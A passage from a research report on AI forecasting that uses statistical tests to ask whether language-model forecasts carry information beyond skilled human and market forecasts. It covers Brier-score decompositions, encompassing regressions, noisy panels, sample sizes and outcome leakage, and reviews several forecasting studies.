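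The average can also hide a few large errors. In the earlier example of the untranslated article, people forecast 20% when the evidence justified 60%. The reward for correcting this error is 0.4² = 0.16, the same as for correcting five-point errors on 64 questions. Outcome training gives a system the most incentive to depart from human forecasts on such questions, but the system needs to see enough of them to learn to recognise them.

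### Why a corrected human forecast may earn most of the reward

Part of the reward is available without any new information about the event. If r(h) is again the recalibrated crowd forecast, the reward splits in two:

E(p − h)² = E(r(h) − h)² + E(p − r(h))²

The first part rewards general corrections, such as moving timid forecasts away from 50%. The second rewards distinguishing between questions on which people give the same forecast. The cross term disappears because the average of p among questions with the same human forecast is r(h).

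In the earlier example, the crowd gave each question in a group a 20% chance, when half had a 2% chance and half had an 18% chance. The full reward for leaving the crowd's forecast is 0.0164. Lowering every forecast to 10% earns 0.01 of that, or 61%. To earn the remaining 0.0064, a system must work out which questions are in which half.

Baron and colleagues applied a general correction to the forecasts of a relatively expert crowd and improved its Brier score by 0.039, more than fifteen times the 0.0025 in the example above. A well-calibrated crowd would gain much less from this. Halawi and colleagues tried a different kind of correction, a weighted average that counted the crowd's forecast four times as heavily as their system's. It improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146.

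General corrections are also easier to learn because they apply to more questions, which averages out the noise in outcomes. In the earlier example of a 20% chance and a 25% forecast, the score difference on one question had a standard deviation of about 0.04. Averaged over 10,000 independent questions, the standard error is 0.0004, so an advantage of 0.0025 is easy to detect. If a correction applies only to one kind of question, such as share offerings by AI companies, the training set might contain 50 examples. The standard error is then about 0.006, more than twice the advantage. Asking the model each question eight times doesn't help much, because all eight answers are scored against the same outcome.

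A model that started with human-like forecasts could therefore learn the general corrections first and improve only slowly after that. It would no longer purely simulate human belief, because its answers would differ from what people say, but most of its information could still come from predicting what they say.

This reasoning assumes that the model starts near skilled human opinion, and many models don't. A small reward for leaving human opinion doesn't give those models a reason to adopt it. When a model forecasts poorly, moving towards the superforecasters usually also means moving towards the truth, so early progress doesn't show which one it is learning. It may also improve without ever coming close to human opinion. Thousands of resolved questions can teach it how often companies file soon after hiring banks, without it having to predict what a forecaster would say.

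Mantic's results fit this second possibility a little better. After training, its model was about as accurate as the leading general-purpose models, but its forecasts were less like theirs. In the best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found, two came from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. If training had mainly taught the model to predict the same skilled people as the other models did, its forecasts should have become more like theirs. But Mantic compared the models' forecasts only with each other, not with those of human forecasters, and a model that started from human opinion and learned different corrections could also have produced forecasts unlike the other models'.

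## What pattern of results would separate the two hypotheses?

An AI that tracks the truth, unlike one that only simulates skilled forecasters, should sometimes be right where those forecasters are wrong. It isn't enough to check whether the AI gave a higher chance to events that every human forecaster thought unlikely, because a system with no insight can also pass that test.

Suppose people give each of many events a 10% chance, and a tenth of the events happen. A bot gives every event 40%. On the events that happen, the bot's Brier score is (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 and the people's is 0.81. Lower is better, so anyone who looks back only at these events will think the bot predicted them. On the other nine-tenths, the bot scores 0.16 and the people score 0.01. Over all the questions, the bot scores 0.18 and the people score 0.09.

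*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the same trap in a simulation of 10,000 random outcomes. One forecaster knew the centre of the distribution behind each outcome and predicted it, while the other deliberately added 2.5. The unbiased forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67, and the biased one had 6.96. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, though, the biased forecaster did better, with 1.61 against 2.12. Lerch and colleagues point to the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which people attributed superior skill to the economists who had predicted it.

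The problem comes from choosing questions by their outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping questions by the forecast instead, then comparing the forecast with the average outcome in each group. If 20% of the events that people rated at 10% happen, their forecasts for that group were too low.

Researchers therefore have to choose the questions before the outcomes are known. They could choose every question on which the AI and the human median differ by at least ten percentage points, or every question on which people have a known bias, such as the pessimism of Bright Line Watch's political experts. They then score the forecasts on all of these questions, whatever the outcomes. The 40% bot fails this test because it disagrees with people on every question and scores worse than they do overall.

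### Testing whether the AI forecast adds information

Economists have a more general test, called an encompassing regression. It uses past questions to find the weights that best predict the outcome from two forecasts together:

y = a + b·h + c·f + error

Here y is the outcome, h is the human forecast, f is the AI forecast and a is a constant. If the AI forecast contains nothing useful that the human forecast lacks, c should be zero. If c is clearly different from zero, the AI forecast has incremental information, meaning it helps predict outcomes even when the human forecast is already known.

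Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, used this method to compare forecasts of US economic output from 1976 to 1986. The forecasts came from a survey of professional forecasters and several statistical models, including one that Fair had built. For growth over the following four quarters, Fair's model kept a weight more than four standard errors from zero, and they concluded that it contained useful information the professionals had overlooked. Their *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models* (1990) again required that no forecast use information from after its date. Clements and Harvey (2010), in *Forecast encompassing tests and probability forecasts*, adapted such tests to probabilities, including cases with few forecasts.

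An AI can add information even if it is less accurate than people. Suppose people give every event a 20% chance, when half of the events have a 10% chance and half have a 30% chance. The AI gives 30% to the first half and 50% to the second, so it is always 20 points too high, and its Brier score is worse than the people's by 0.03 on average. But subtracting 20 points from its forecasts gives the true probabilities, and the regression can do this by setting a to −0.2, b to 0 and c to 1.

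Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, express the same idea in terms of disagreement. If the human forecast may move any fixed fraction of the way towards the AI forecast, or away from it, the largest possible improvement in the Brier score is

(E[(f − h)(h − y)])² / E(f − h)²

Combining the AI's forecast with the human forecast doesn't improve accuracy if the AI's disagreement with people is unrelated to the people's errors, however large the disagreement is. A simulator whose imitation errors are purely random therefore adds nothing to an exactly measured human forecast.

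*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* makes a related proposal to score systems by how much they outperform the human crowd. A benchmark could then show the systems past market prices, because copying a price would earn no credit.

However, a nonzero weight does not always mean that the AI's forecast contains new information about the event. Fair and Shiller give an example that is easy to apply to the OpenAI question. Suppose the crowd's forecast was 20% last week. News since then justifies 35%, but only a third of the crowd has reacted, so the average is now 25%. If crowds regularly under-react in this way, the best prediction is three times the new forecast minus twice the old one: 3 × 25% − 2 × 20% = 35%. A bot that repeats last week's crowd forecast would therefore get a weight of −2. To rule out this explanation, researchers can include the crowd's earlier forecasts in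 the regression.

### How a noisy panel can make a simulator look informed

A more common false positive arises because researchers observe skilled human opinion only indirectly, through the forecasts of one panel. Another equally skilled panel would have given slightly different forecasts.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with an example about ice cream sales. On hot days, people buy more ice cream and more people drown in swimming pools. If researchers control for the recorded temperature, ice cream sales no longer help predict drownings. But if they can only control for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt, sales can still appear to predict drownings, because they carry information about the temperature that the ratings missed. In simulations of 120 days, this happened 92% of the time.

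A simulator can be like the ice cream sales. Suppose skilled people share a well-calibrated judgment about each question, but each person's forecast misses it by a random error, typically 15 percentage points. A simulator predicts the shared judgment with a typical random error of five points and has no other information about the event. The regression gives more weight to the forecast with less noise. The average of five people has a noise variance of 0.15² / 5 = 0.0045, while the simulator's is 0.05² = 0.0025. The simulator therefore gets 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.0025), or 64%, of the weight. The table repeats this calculation for larger panels and gives the improvement from combining the two forecasts.

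| People on the panel | Simulator's share of the weight | Apparent improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 0.0029 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.0011 |
| 50 | 15% | 0.00007 |
| 500 | 2% | less than 0.00001 |

The combined forecast is more accurate than the panel's, but only because it is a better estimate of human opinion.

Adding more questions makes this mistake more likely, because even a small spurious weight eventually becomes statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a redundant measure would seem to add information when 60% of the variation in each measurement was noise. It happened 48% of the time with 3,000 observations and 76% of the time with 30,000, even though the correlations were weaker in the larger example. A test that works properly should make this mistake only 5% of the time.

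Tiwari and colleagues found that language models made smaller corrections to forecasts from larger crowds and busier markets. They suggest that larger crowds may leave a model less to add. That is plausible, but the table shows that a pure simulator would produce the same pattern, because small crowds are noisier.

A large panel mostly solves the problem. If only a small panel is available, researchers can split it at random into two halves, A and B. They use past questions to learn how to predict A's forecast from B's and the AI's, then put that prediction into the regression in place of A's forecast. If the AI only simulates the panel, the prediction already includes everything the AI's forecast reveals about human opinion, so the AI's forecast should get no further weight. The method needs more questions than an ordinary regression, but it removes the effect of the panel members' independent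 errors.

Splitting the panel can't remove an unpredictable error that both halves make, such as the misread press release described earlier, so a simulator that doesn't make that error would still have a small advantage.

The regression also needs to include a recalibrated human forecast. Otherwise, a simulator that has only learned to correct people's underconfident forecasts could receive weight. Tiwari and colleagues therefore compare their combined forecasts with a recalibrated human or statistical forecast. They fit each correction only on questions that had already resolved, so neither side benefits from hindsight.

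### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the true chance of an event is 20%, people forecast 10% and the AI forecasts 20%. If the event happens, the AI's Brier score is better by 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17. If it doesn't, the AI's score is worse by 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. The AI's average advantage is

0.2 × 0.17 − 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.01

The advantage on a single question is either 0.17 or −0.03, so its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.08/√n. An average advantage of 0.01 equals two standard errors when n is 256.

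More generally, if the true chance is p and people are wrong by an amount δ, the number of questions is

n = 16p(1 − p) / δ²

When the true chance is 20%, detecting an error of 20 points takes only 64 questions, compared with about a thousand for the five-point error in the earlier example. With these sample sizes, the result still depends heavily on luck. For example, with 256 questions, an AI with a real advantage of 0.01 has only about an even chance of finishing two standard errors ahead. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 500 questions.

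Only questions on which the AI and the human forecasters disagree count towards these totals. If they disagree by ten points on a quarter of questions, researchers need human forecasts on about 1,000 questions to find 256 that count.

Most comparisons are much smaller. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested AI systems on 287 questions, only 54 of which had a market price. The best three systems scored slightly above the market. With 54 questions like those in the example, even a real advantage of 0.01 would be less than one standard error. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which a noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

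The questions also have to be independent, and questions about the same period often aren't. If 256 questions come in groups of eight, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 57 independent questions (256 / (1 + 7 × 0.5)). *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes how correlated questions can reward gambling. Before the 2024 US election, a system could have based all its forecasts about politics in 2025 on a guess about which candidate would win. If the guess was right, the system would seem to have beaten cautious people on dozens of separate questions, even though its success depended on that one guess. The paper recommends testing over several periods, each with its own forecast date, so that no single event decides the result.

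### Later news, more reading and new inferences

A real advantage over a human panel can have three sources, which don't count equally against simulation.

The AI may simply have seen later news than the human forecasters. Fair and Shiller noticed that the professional survey had a "considerable advantage" over two commercial forecasts for the current quarter, because the professionals answered later in the quarter. The same could happen in Metaculus's tournaments, where the bots forecast shortly before a question closes and the professionals may have answered earlier. A fair test compares forecasts made at the same time.

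The AI may also have read more than the panel. In Wang and colleagues' test, models that read more pages per question tended to gain more from searching (rank correlation 0.83 across eight models). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained little. A correlation across eight models can't show that reading caused the gains, though that is the obvious explanation. An AI that beats the panel by reading more isn't simulating the panel, which had not read those pages, but it could still be simulating a skilled person who had.

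Or the AI may have drawn an inference that no person would draw from the same evidence, such as one based on a pattern spread across thousands of company filings. This kind of advantage would be evidence that the AI is not simulating any realistic human.

Researchers could measure the three sources separately by adding better-informed panels. The table gives invented scores for such an experiment.

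| Forecaster | Brier score | Source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Panel that forecasts on Monday | 0.100 | |
| Panel that forecasts on Friday, with the AI | 0.094 | Later news |
| Friday panel with the AI's documents and ample time to study them | 0.088 | More reading |
| The AI | 0.085 | Inferences the panel did not make |

In this example, only 0.003 of the AI's 0.015 advantage comes from its own inferences. By the formula above, detecting that 0.003 would take about 850 independent questions with true chances near 20%. Some of it could still come from the AI leaving out the panel's random errors, so the best-informed panel would also need to be large.

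### Leakage can look like insight

Leaked outcomes will also let a system beat people, and its forecast will keep its weight in an encompassing regression. Even a little leakage matters. Suppose a simulator matches people's well-calibrated 20% forecasts on 19 of every 20 questions but has the leaked answer to the other one. On the leaked questions it scores 0 while people average 0.16, so its overall advantage is 0.16 / 20 = 0.008, nearly as large as the 0.01 advantage in the sample-size example.

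Live questions avoid this problem, but researchers who need hundreds quickly may instead use past events and tell the model to ignore what it knows about them. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with nine models and about 477 Metaculus questions. All the models were probably trained on text about the outcomes of 201 questions, while the other 276 or so resolved after every model's training cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups.

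The models did much better on the questions whose answers they had probably seen. The instruction removed 48% of the gap in Brier scores overall, including 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics.

The later questions might just have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that quarter, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was in September, did worse, at 0.204. On questions after both cutoffs, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. This is good evidence that DeepSeek's earlier lead came from leakage.

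Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem. The models trained most heavily to reason made no reference to later events in 98.8% of their explanations, but their gap was larger than the other models', at 0.097 against 0.067. In Graham and colleagues' survey experiment, GPT-5.4 answered for early 2020 as if it knew nothing of the pandemic, so an instruction to ignore later events may work for some tasks. But Li and colleagues' results show that researchers can't rely on such an instruction when they score forecasts.

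Leakage can also come from the way researchers choose past questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. If researchers in 2025 use only resolved questions, a model given the date can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' data had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary. It recommends using a question only if researchers could have confirmed either answer by the time they choose it.

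Search engines can also leak later knowledge by using it to choose which old pages to return. In the same paper, a search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although the date became strongly associated with politics only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. The paper also reports that GPT-4o, when coaxed, described an event from the month after its stated training cutoff, although the details might have been predictable from earlier reports. The paper suggests leaving a few months between a model's cutoff and the first question.

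Wang and colleagues took several of these precautions. They set all 287 questions on 1 July 2026, after the training cutoffs of the models they tested, and combined an archive of older pages with a filtered web search. In one set of runs, the filter withheld 16% of the roughly 300,000 web pages it checked. It also blocked prediction-market sites, so models could not copy the price directly. Such backtests help find promising systems, but a claim that an AI knows more than skilled people should also hold up on questions that are still open.

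### Asking for a forecast and a prediction of the human median

This report also proposes an experiment that would ask the model for its own forecast, f, on each open question and its estimate, q, of the median forecast of a specified group, such as ten professionals with three days to research the question.

A simulator of professional forecasters should give roughly the same number when asked for its own forecast and when asked to predict the professionals' median. A truth-tracker should give different numbers whenever it expects the professionals to be wrong. In the example of the untranslated article about OpenAI, a truth-tracker would forecast 60% itself and predict a human median of 20%. The 40-point difference is its estimate of how much the professionals' forecast is too low.

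Researchers would also collect the group's actual forecasts, recalibrate them to get r(h), and wait for the outcomes. They would then use a regression to test whether the difference predicts the human error:

y − r(h) = a + c(f − q) + error

If c is close to 1, people are wrong by about as much as the difference between the model's two answers implies. If c is close to 0, that difference is useless for estimating how wrong people are.

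This design is less vulnerable to a small, noisy panel. In the ordinary regression, a simulator gets weight because its forecast contains information about human opinion that the panel's average lacks. Here, subtracting q removes that information and leaves only random variation between two answers, which can't predict outcomes. A small panel still makes the result less precise, so the test may need more questions.

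The model should give the two answers in separate conversations, with the same documents, because being shown a human forecast can change its own. When Tiwari and colleagues showed a model the existing forecast, the most it could improve that forecast fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072 Brier points. Researchers should also check that q is close to the panel's real median, since a model that can't predict people's forecasts could produce differences that have nothing to do with human error. They should recalibrate q as well as h, because otherwise the model could appear to succeed just by correcting for people's forecasts being too close to 50%.

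A clear positive result would show that the model isn't just simulating the specified group. A null result would be ambiguous, because a model that tracks the truth would also give the same number twice if its own forecast matched the professionals'. Researchers should also try several wordings of the request for f, because a model might give the conventional answer to an ordinary question even if it could make a better prediction, as Cunningham's Venus example suggests.

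The closest precedent is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts it to train language models not to simply agree with users. The Bayesian Truth Serum is meant for questions without a known answer, whereas the forecasting version would use outcomes to check whether the difference between the two answers was right.

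### What each hypothesis predicts

Errors that an AI shares with people don't by themselves show simulation, because bad luck causes shared errors too. If an event with a 10% chance happens, every good forecaster has a large error on it. Wang and colleagues report that some of their systems followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong. They found these cases by examining failures, so the selection trap applies here too. A truth-tracker would also follow a consensus that is usually right, and would sometimes be wrong as a result.

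Predictable human errors are more informative. If events that people rate at 20% happen only 10% of the time, researchers can check whether the AI rates the same events near 20% or near 10%.

Contradictions between an AI's own forecasts are another clue, and they can be found without a human panel. For example, a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that a forecasting system based on GPT-5.1 often broke rules like this. They trained a second model to reconcile its forecasts on related questions, which reduced the inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. The original forecasts evidently didn't make the best use of the system's evidence. But a system that tracks the truth imperfectly would also contradict itself, so contradictions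 favour simulation only if people make the same ones.

The table compares a truth-tracker with simulators of three human targets. It assumes that researchers have enough independent questions, have corrected for noise in the human forecasts and have ruled out leakage. A forecast "adds information" if it keeps its weight in the encompassing regression.

| Observation | Truth-tracker | Simulator of the panel | Simulator of the recalibrated crowd | Simulator of a skilled human with a month and every document |
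|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score close to the panel's | Possible | Expected | Expected if the panel needs little correction | Possible |
| AI adds information to the panel's uncorrected forecast | Yes, if people miss something it can detect | No | Yes, if the panel needs correction | Yes, if the panel missed something |
| AI adds information to the recalibrated forecast | Yes, if people miss more than a general correction can fix | No | No | Yes, if more study helps |
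| AI adds information to forecasts by people who have studied the same documents for a month | Possible, through new inferences | No | No | No |
| Difference between the AI's forecast and its estimate of the panel's median predicts human errors | Yes, if it can predict both people and their errors | No | Not after recalibrating the estimate | Yes, if it can also predict the ordinary panel |
| AI repeats predictable human errors | Only those it can't detect from its evidence | Yes | Only those that a general correction can't fix | Only those that survive long study |
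| AI's forecasts on related questions contradict each other | Only through noise or limited reasoning | In the same ways as the panel's | In much the same ways as the panel's | Less often than the panel's |

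## Do AI forecasts contain information that human forecasts lack?

Some AI forecasts seem to contain information that market prices lack, because combining the two predicts outcomes slightly better than the price alone. This gain almost disappears in one of the busiest markets. Most of the evidence comes from past questions, and the studies usually compare the AI with a price or a crowd forecast. A large panel of skilled people with the same documents would be a much harder standard. The results therefore count against some kinds of human-belief simulator but not others.

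### A system that loses to the market but improves on it

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a language model separately research a question and make a forecast. Another copy finds the points on which the ten disagree, searches for facts that might settle them, and revises the average forecast if it is confident. A final step pushes the forecast away from 50% by raising its odds to the power 1.73.

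The researchers tested the system on 322 prediction markets about politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. They asked about each market at five different dates, which made 1,610 questions. The system's Brier score was 0.1258, clearly worse than the market price's 0.1106 (lower is better). They then found the weighted average of the two forecasts that best predicted the outcomes, using non-negative weights that added up to 1. The system's weight was 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) and the price's was 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80). This average scored 0.106, better than either forecast alone. For example, if the price was 20% and the system's forecast was 41%, the best average was about 27%.

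These figures also show how far the system's forecasts were from the prices. Let D be the average squared distance between them, and let w* be the best weight for the AI forecast. A mix that gives the AI forecast weight w has the Brier score

B(w) = B(price) − 2w·w*·D + w²·D

When w is 1, the mix is just the AI forecast, so the AI's score exceeds the price's by (1 − 2w*)D. D is therefore 0.0152 / 0.34, or about 0.045, which means the system typically differed from the price by 21 percentage points. As a check, the formula implies that the best mix improves on the price by w*²D, or about 0.005, which agrees with the reported scores.

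A simulator that aimed at the market price and missed by 21 points at random would have scored about 0.155. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.126, so it must often have departed from the price in the direction of the outcome. This is good evidence that it wasn't simulating the market with random errors. It also wasn't closely simulating a recalibrated price, at least if the recalibration resembled the system's own final step, which moves a forecast by at most 12 points. A system that predicted the price accurately and then applied that step would have stayed closer to the price.

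An AI simulating a skilled person who had run the same searches could still have produced this result, because that person might have read articles the traders missed. Some of the 0.33 could also be a false positive caused by noise in the human forecasts, since the researchers required only 5,000 traded contracts per market.

Another weakness of the test is that five questions about the same market share one outcome, so the 1,610 questions contain much less information than 1,610 independent questions would. If the researchers treated the questions as independent when they calculated the intervals, the intervals are too narrow.

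Leakage is also possible because the markets had already resolved. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results revealed something from after the forecast date, and each forecast draws on many results. If an answer leaks completely, giving the AI forecast a third of the weight cuts the squared error on that question by 55%, or about 0.06 on average. Leaks on one question in thirteen could then explain the whole gain, if mixing did no harm on the other questions. Removing every suspicious search response changed the system's score by only 0.0002, but the researchers tested this on ForecastBench questions, not on these markets.

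They also ran a live test in August 2025, which rules out leaked outcomes. They kept market prices out of the prompt and blocked the main prediction-market sites. On the 64 markets that resolved within days, the system scored 0.1002 and the price scored 0.1111. With gaps of about 20 points between its forecasts and the prices, the standard error of the difference in scores is nearly 0.02, so the system's lead of 0.011 could easily be luck.

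In markets that were still open, the average squared distance between the system's forecasts and the market prices was 0.091 without search and 0.052 with it, or typical gaps of about 30 and 23 percentage points. Reading the news moved the system closer to human opinion, even though it couldn't look up the prices. This would happen whether the system was estimating the truth or simulating what people believe.

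The system did better on an easier set of 76 market questions from ForecastBench, scoring 0.075 against 0.097 for the market price. The best mix of the two gave the price a weight of only 0.14. However, Alur and colleagues report the same score of 0.075 for runs with the price in the prompt. Without the price, the system scored 0.085. If the 0.075 forecasts already took account of the price, it is not surprising that adding it again didn't help.

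### Beating the price with the price in the prompt

A system that already has the market price must add something to beat it. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested such a system, BLF, whose prompt includes the market price for market questions. After each search, a language model updates a probability, a list of evidence on each side and a list of open questions. BLF's final forecast combines several independent runs.

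The test used 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, half market questions and half dataset questions. Murphy compared BLF with a baseline that needs no language model. The baseline repeats the market price on market questions and gives the historical frequency of similar outcomes on dataset questions. Scores are on ForecastBench's Brier Index, where higher is better.

| Questions | Baseline | BLF | Difference |
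|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 81.5 | 83.8 | +2.3, not significant |
| Dataset | 58.3 | 62.7 | +4.5, significant |
| Overall | 69.9 | 73.3 | +3.4, significant |

BLF therefore beat the combined baseline, but it did not clearly beat the human crowd. Its lead on market questions came entirely from the November set, where it was 5.1 points ahead. On the October set it was 0.1 points behind. The significant result came from dataset questions, where the baseline was a historical frequency rather than a human forecast. A simulator of a person who looks up the latest data would also beat that baseline, so the result isn't evidence against the idea that BLF simulates skilled people.

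Even the dataset result is less certain than Murphy's significance test suggests. Many dataset questions resolve at several dates, so 200 questions produced 591 outcomes. The test resampled these outcomes separately, as if they were independent, but a share price that is high after 30 days will often still be high after 90.

In a further experiment, BLF's language model scored 78.9 on market questions without the running summary, worse than if it had repeated the price it was given. The summary raised the score by 5.3 points and reduced the typical spread between separate runs from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. Some of the improvement may therefore come from handling the price more consistently rather than from finding information that traders had missed.

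### What models can add without reading the news

Tiwari and colleagues tested four fairly small language models on 4,974 questions that had already resolved, without letting them search or see the human forecast. The models' stated training cutoffs were at least 31 days before each forecast date. The best model's Brier score was 0.0946, about 25% worse than the 0.0757 for the existing forecasts after recalibration. But adding the four models' forecasts to the existing ones improved the score from 0.0757 to 0.0732, a gain of 0.0025 (95% interval 0.0014 to 0.0037).

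Unless the models saw the outcomes in training, this gain can't come from later news or more research. The models may have learned how often certain kinds of events happen, or which kinds of questions people tend to misjudge. Recalibrating the existing forecasts first also makes it harder to explain the gain as a general correction for underconfident crowds. The researchers let the weights differ between sources, so the models could have helped correct a bias specific to one website, but using the same weights for every source still produced a gain of 0.0015.

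The gain from adding the models' forecasts depended heavily on the human forecast they were added to. Tiwari and colleagues gave the models a combined weight that averaged 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. The gain was 0.0037 on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, but only 0.0004 on Polymarket, a large real-money market. The Polymarket gain was indistinguishable from zero, even with 1,904 questions.

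These results are evidence against the AI simulating each crowd's forecast, including its random errors. But the AI could still be simulating skilled opinion in general, which could improve on small crowds' forecasts because those are noisier. On a later, held-out set of 1,173 questions, the gain was 0.0023, with an interval from −0.0004 to 0.0049. This is close to the original estimate but too imprecise to confirm it.

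Another 520 of the 4,974 questions had no human forecast, and the models were compared with statistical forecasts of data such as economic indicators. The models improved the average score from 0.174 to 0.169. With no human forecasts to compare, this shows only that the models added something to the statistical forecasts.

### The evidence that models add almost nothing

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) is the main evidence on the other side. The preprint lists no individual authors, and its publisher develops forecasting systems. It covers about 371,000 forecasts from models that ForecastBench itself ran, across 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026.

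The preprint measures incremental information by fitting two regressions to the outcomes. The first predicts each outcome from the market price alone, which also recalibrates the price. The second uses both the price and the AI forecast. The measure is the average, over all questions, of

ln(probability from price and AI forecast) − ln(probability from price alone)

where both probabilities refer to what actually happened. Because it uses natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat. A gain of 0.09 nats would raise a typical probability for the actual outcome from 70% to about 77%. A gain of 0.001 nats would raise it from 70% to 70.07%.

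Adding even a useless forecast to a regression appears to help a little, because the extra variable lets the regression fit some of the noise in its data. With N questions, this false gain averages about 1/(2N) nats, which is 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.01 for 50. The newest rounds have the fewest resolved questions, so without a correction the newest models would look better than they are. After subtracting the false gain, Vaticinus Research found that the models added 0.0012 nats on average.

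The estimate fell by about 0.004 nats a year as models improved, and models released in 2026 averaged −0.0024. An extra forecast can't contain less than no information, so a negative average must reflect luck or an excessive correction. The decline therefore isn't good evidence that newer models' forecasts contain less information than older models' forecasts, but it does suggest that better models had not brought a large gain.

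Superforecasters did much better than the models in the only round with published human forecasts. In the preprint's analysis, 23 superforecasters who each answered at least 20 market questions had an average gain of 0.091 nats after the same correction. On the 56 questions they answered between them, the superforecasters' gain was 0.084 nats and the models' was −0.003. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.004 to 0.177 nats, so the human advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

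Later news may explain part of that advantage. The comparison price appears to be the freeze value, so the superforecasters had about ten more days of news, and some may have seen newer prices. The correction for false gains is also an approximation, and it is least reliable for small samples. A typical superforecaster in the analysis answered about 28 market questions, too few to test the result on questions left out of the regression. The superforecasters' median beat the price by a wide margin, scoring 0.087 against 0.131 on the Brier scale, but the same difference in timing affects that comparison.

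Vaticinus Research also shows that a popular way to measure an AI's advantage over the market, subtracting its Brier score from the price's, doesn't measure added information. If all systems answer the same questions, the subtraction ranks them in the same order as their Brier scores. A copy of the price scores zero, but a near-copy can still rank first if every other system does worse. In the July 2024 round, the price scored 0.069 and beat all 130 model setups. Of the top 15 setups, 14 had the price in their prompts, including the top one, which scored 0.100 and had −0.0005 nats of added information.

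### Why the studies seem to disagree

The ensemble gains and the near-zero result use different units, but they can be roughly converted. Moving a forecast by a small distance d to the correct probability p improves its expected Brier score by d² and its expected log score by about d² / (2p(1 − p)) nats. For a calibrated forecast, the average of p(1 − p) equals its Brier score, so the gain in nats is roughly the Brier gain divided by twice the original Brier score. The first three rows of the table use this approximation.

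| AI or human forecasts | Forecast they were added to | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | Prices in 322 markets | about 0.02 |
| Tiwari and colleagues' four models | Market and crowd forecasts | about 0.02 |
| The same four models | Polymarket prices only | about 0.003 |
| ForecastBench's own models | Market prices | 0.001 |
| Outside teams' systems on ForecastBench | Market prices | 0.004 |
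| Individual superforecasters | Market prices | 0.09 |

The results nearly agree for Polymarket, where models without research add very little to the market price. The price already reflects the news and the judgment of many traders, so a model whose knowledge ends months earlier would struggle to add to it, even if it tracked the truth. The near-zero result is therefore compatible with the models simulating human belief, but doesn't show that they do.

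The AIA Forecaster's larger gain may come from its research. It makes many searches for each question, while the Vaticinus average includes hundreds of setups, many of which had no news. Outside teams' systems, which often do research, added more than ForecastBench's own models. But their average gain falls to nearly zero without their best round, and some search the live web, where they can come across the outcomes. Vaticinus Research sensibly treats the importance of research as a hypothesis.

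An average can also hide a good system among many poor ones. The AIA Forecaster is a single, carefully designed system, and the preprint's data are too noisy to rank individual systems by how much information they add. A system's rank on one half of the questions barely predicted its rank on the other half (correlation 0.09).

Recalibration may account for some of the remaining difference. The Vaticinus test corrected the price before adding the AI forecast, but Alur and colleagues mixed their system's forecasts with the uncorrected price. If prices in their 322 markets were too close to 50%, a system that moves its forecasts away from 50% could receive some weight in the mix for that reason alone.

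If research explains the AIA Forecaster's gain, the gain is weaker evidence against simulation, because a model simulating a diligent person with the same search results would also gain from them.

### Why shared errors are hard to interpret

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared GPT-5 models with 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench and found a correlation of 0.963 between the human and AI errors. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together, so this looks like strong support for the view that the AI forecasts simulate human belief.

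Much of such a correlation can come from luck. Let p be the true chance of an event. A forecaster's error is

f − y = (f − p) + (p − y)

The first part is the forecaster's own misjudgment. The second part is the luck in the outcome, and it is identical for everyone who forecasts the question. If two forecasters' misjudgments are unrelated to each other and have the same variance s², and the luck has variance L, the correlation between their errors is

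L / (L + s²)

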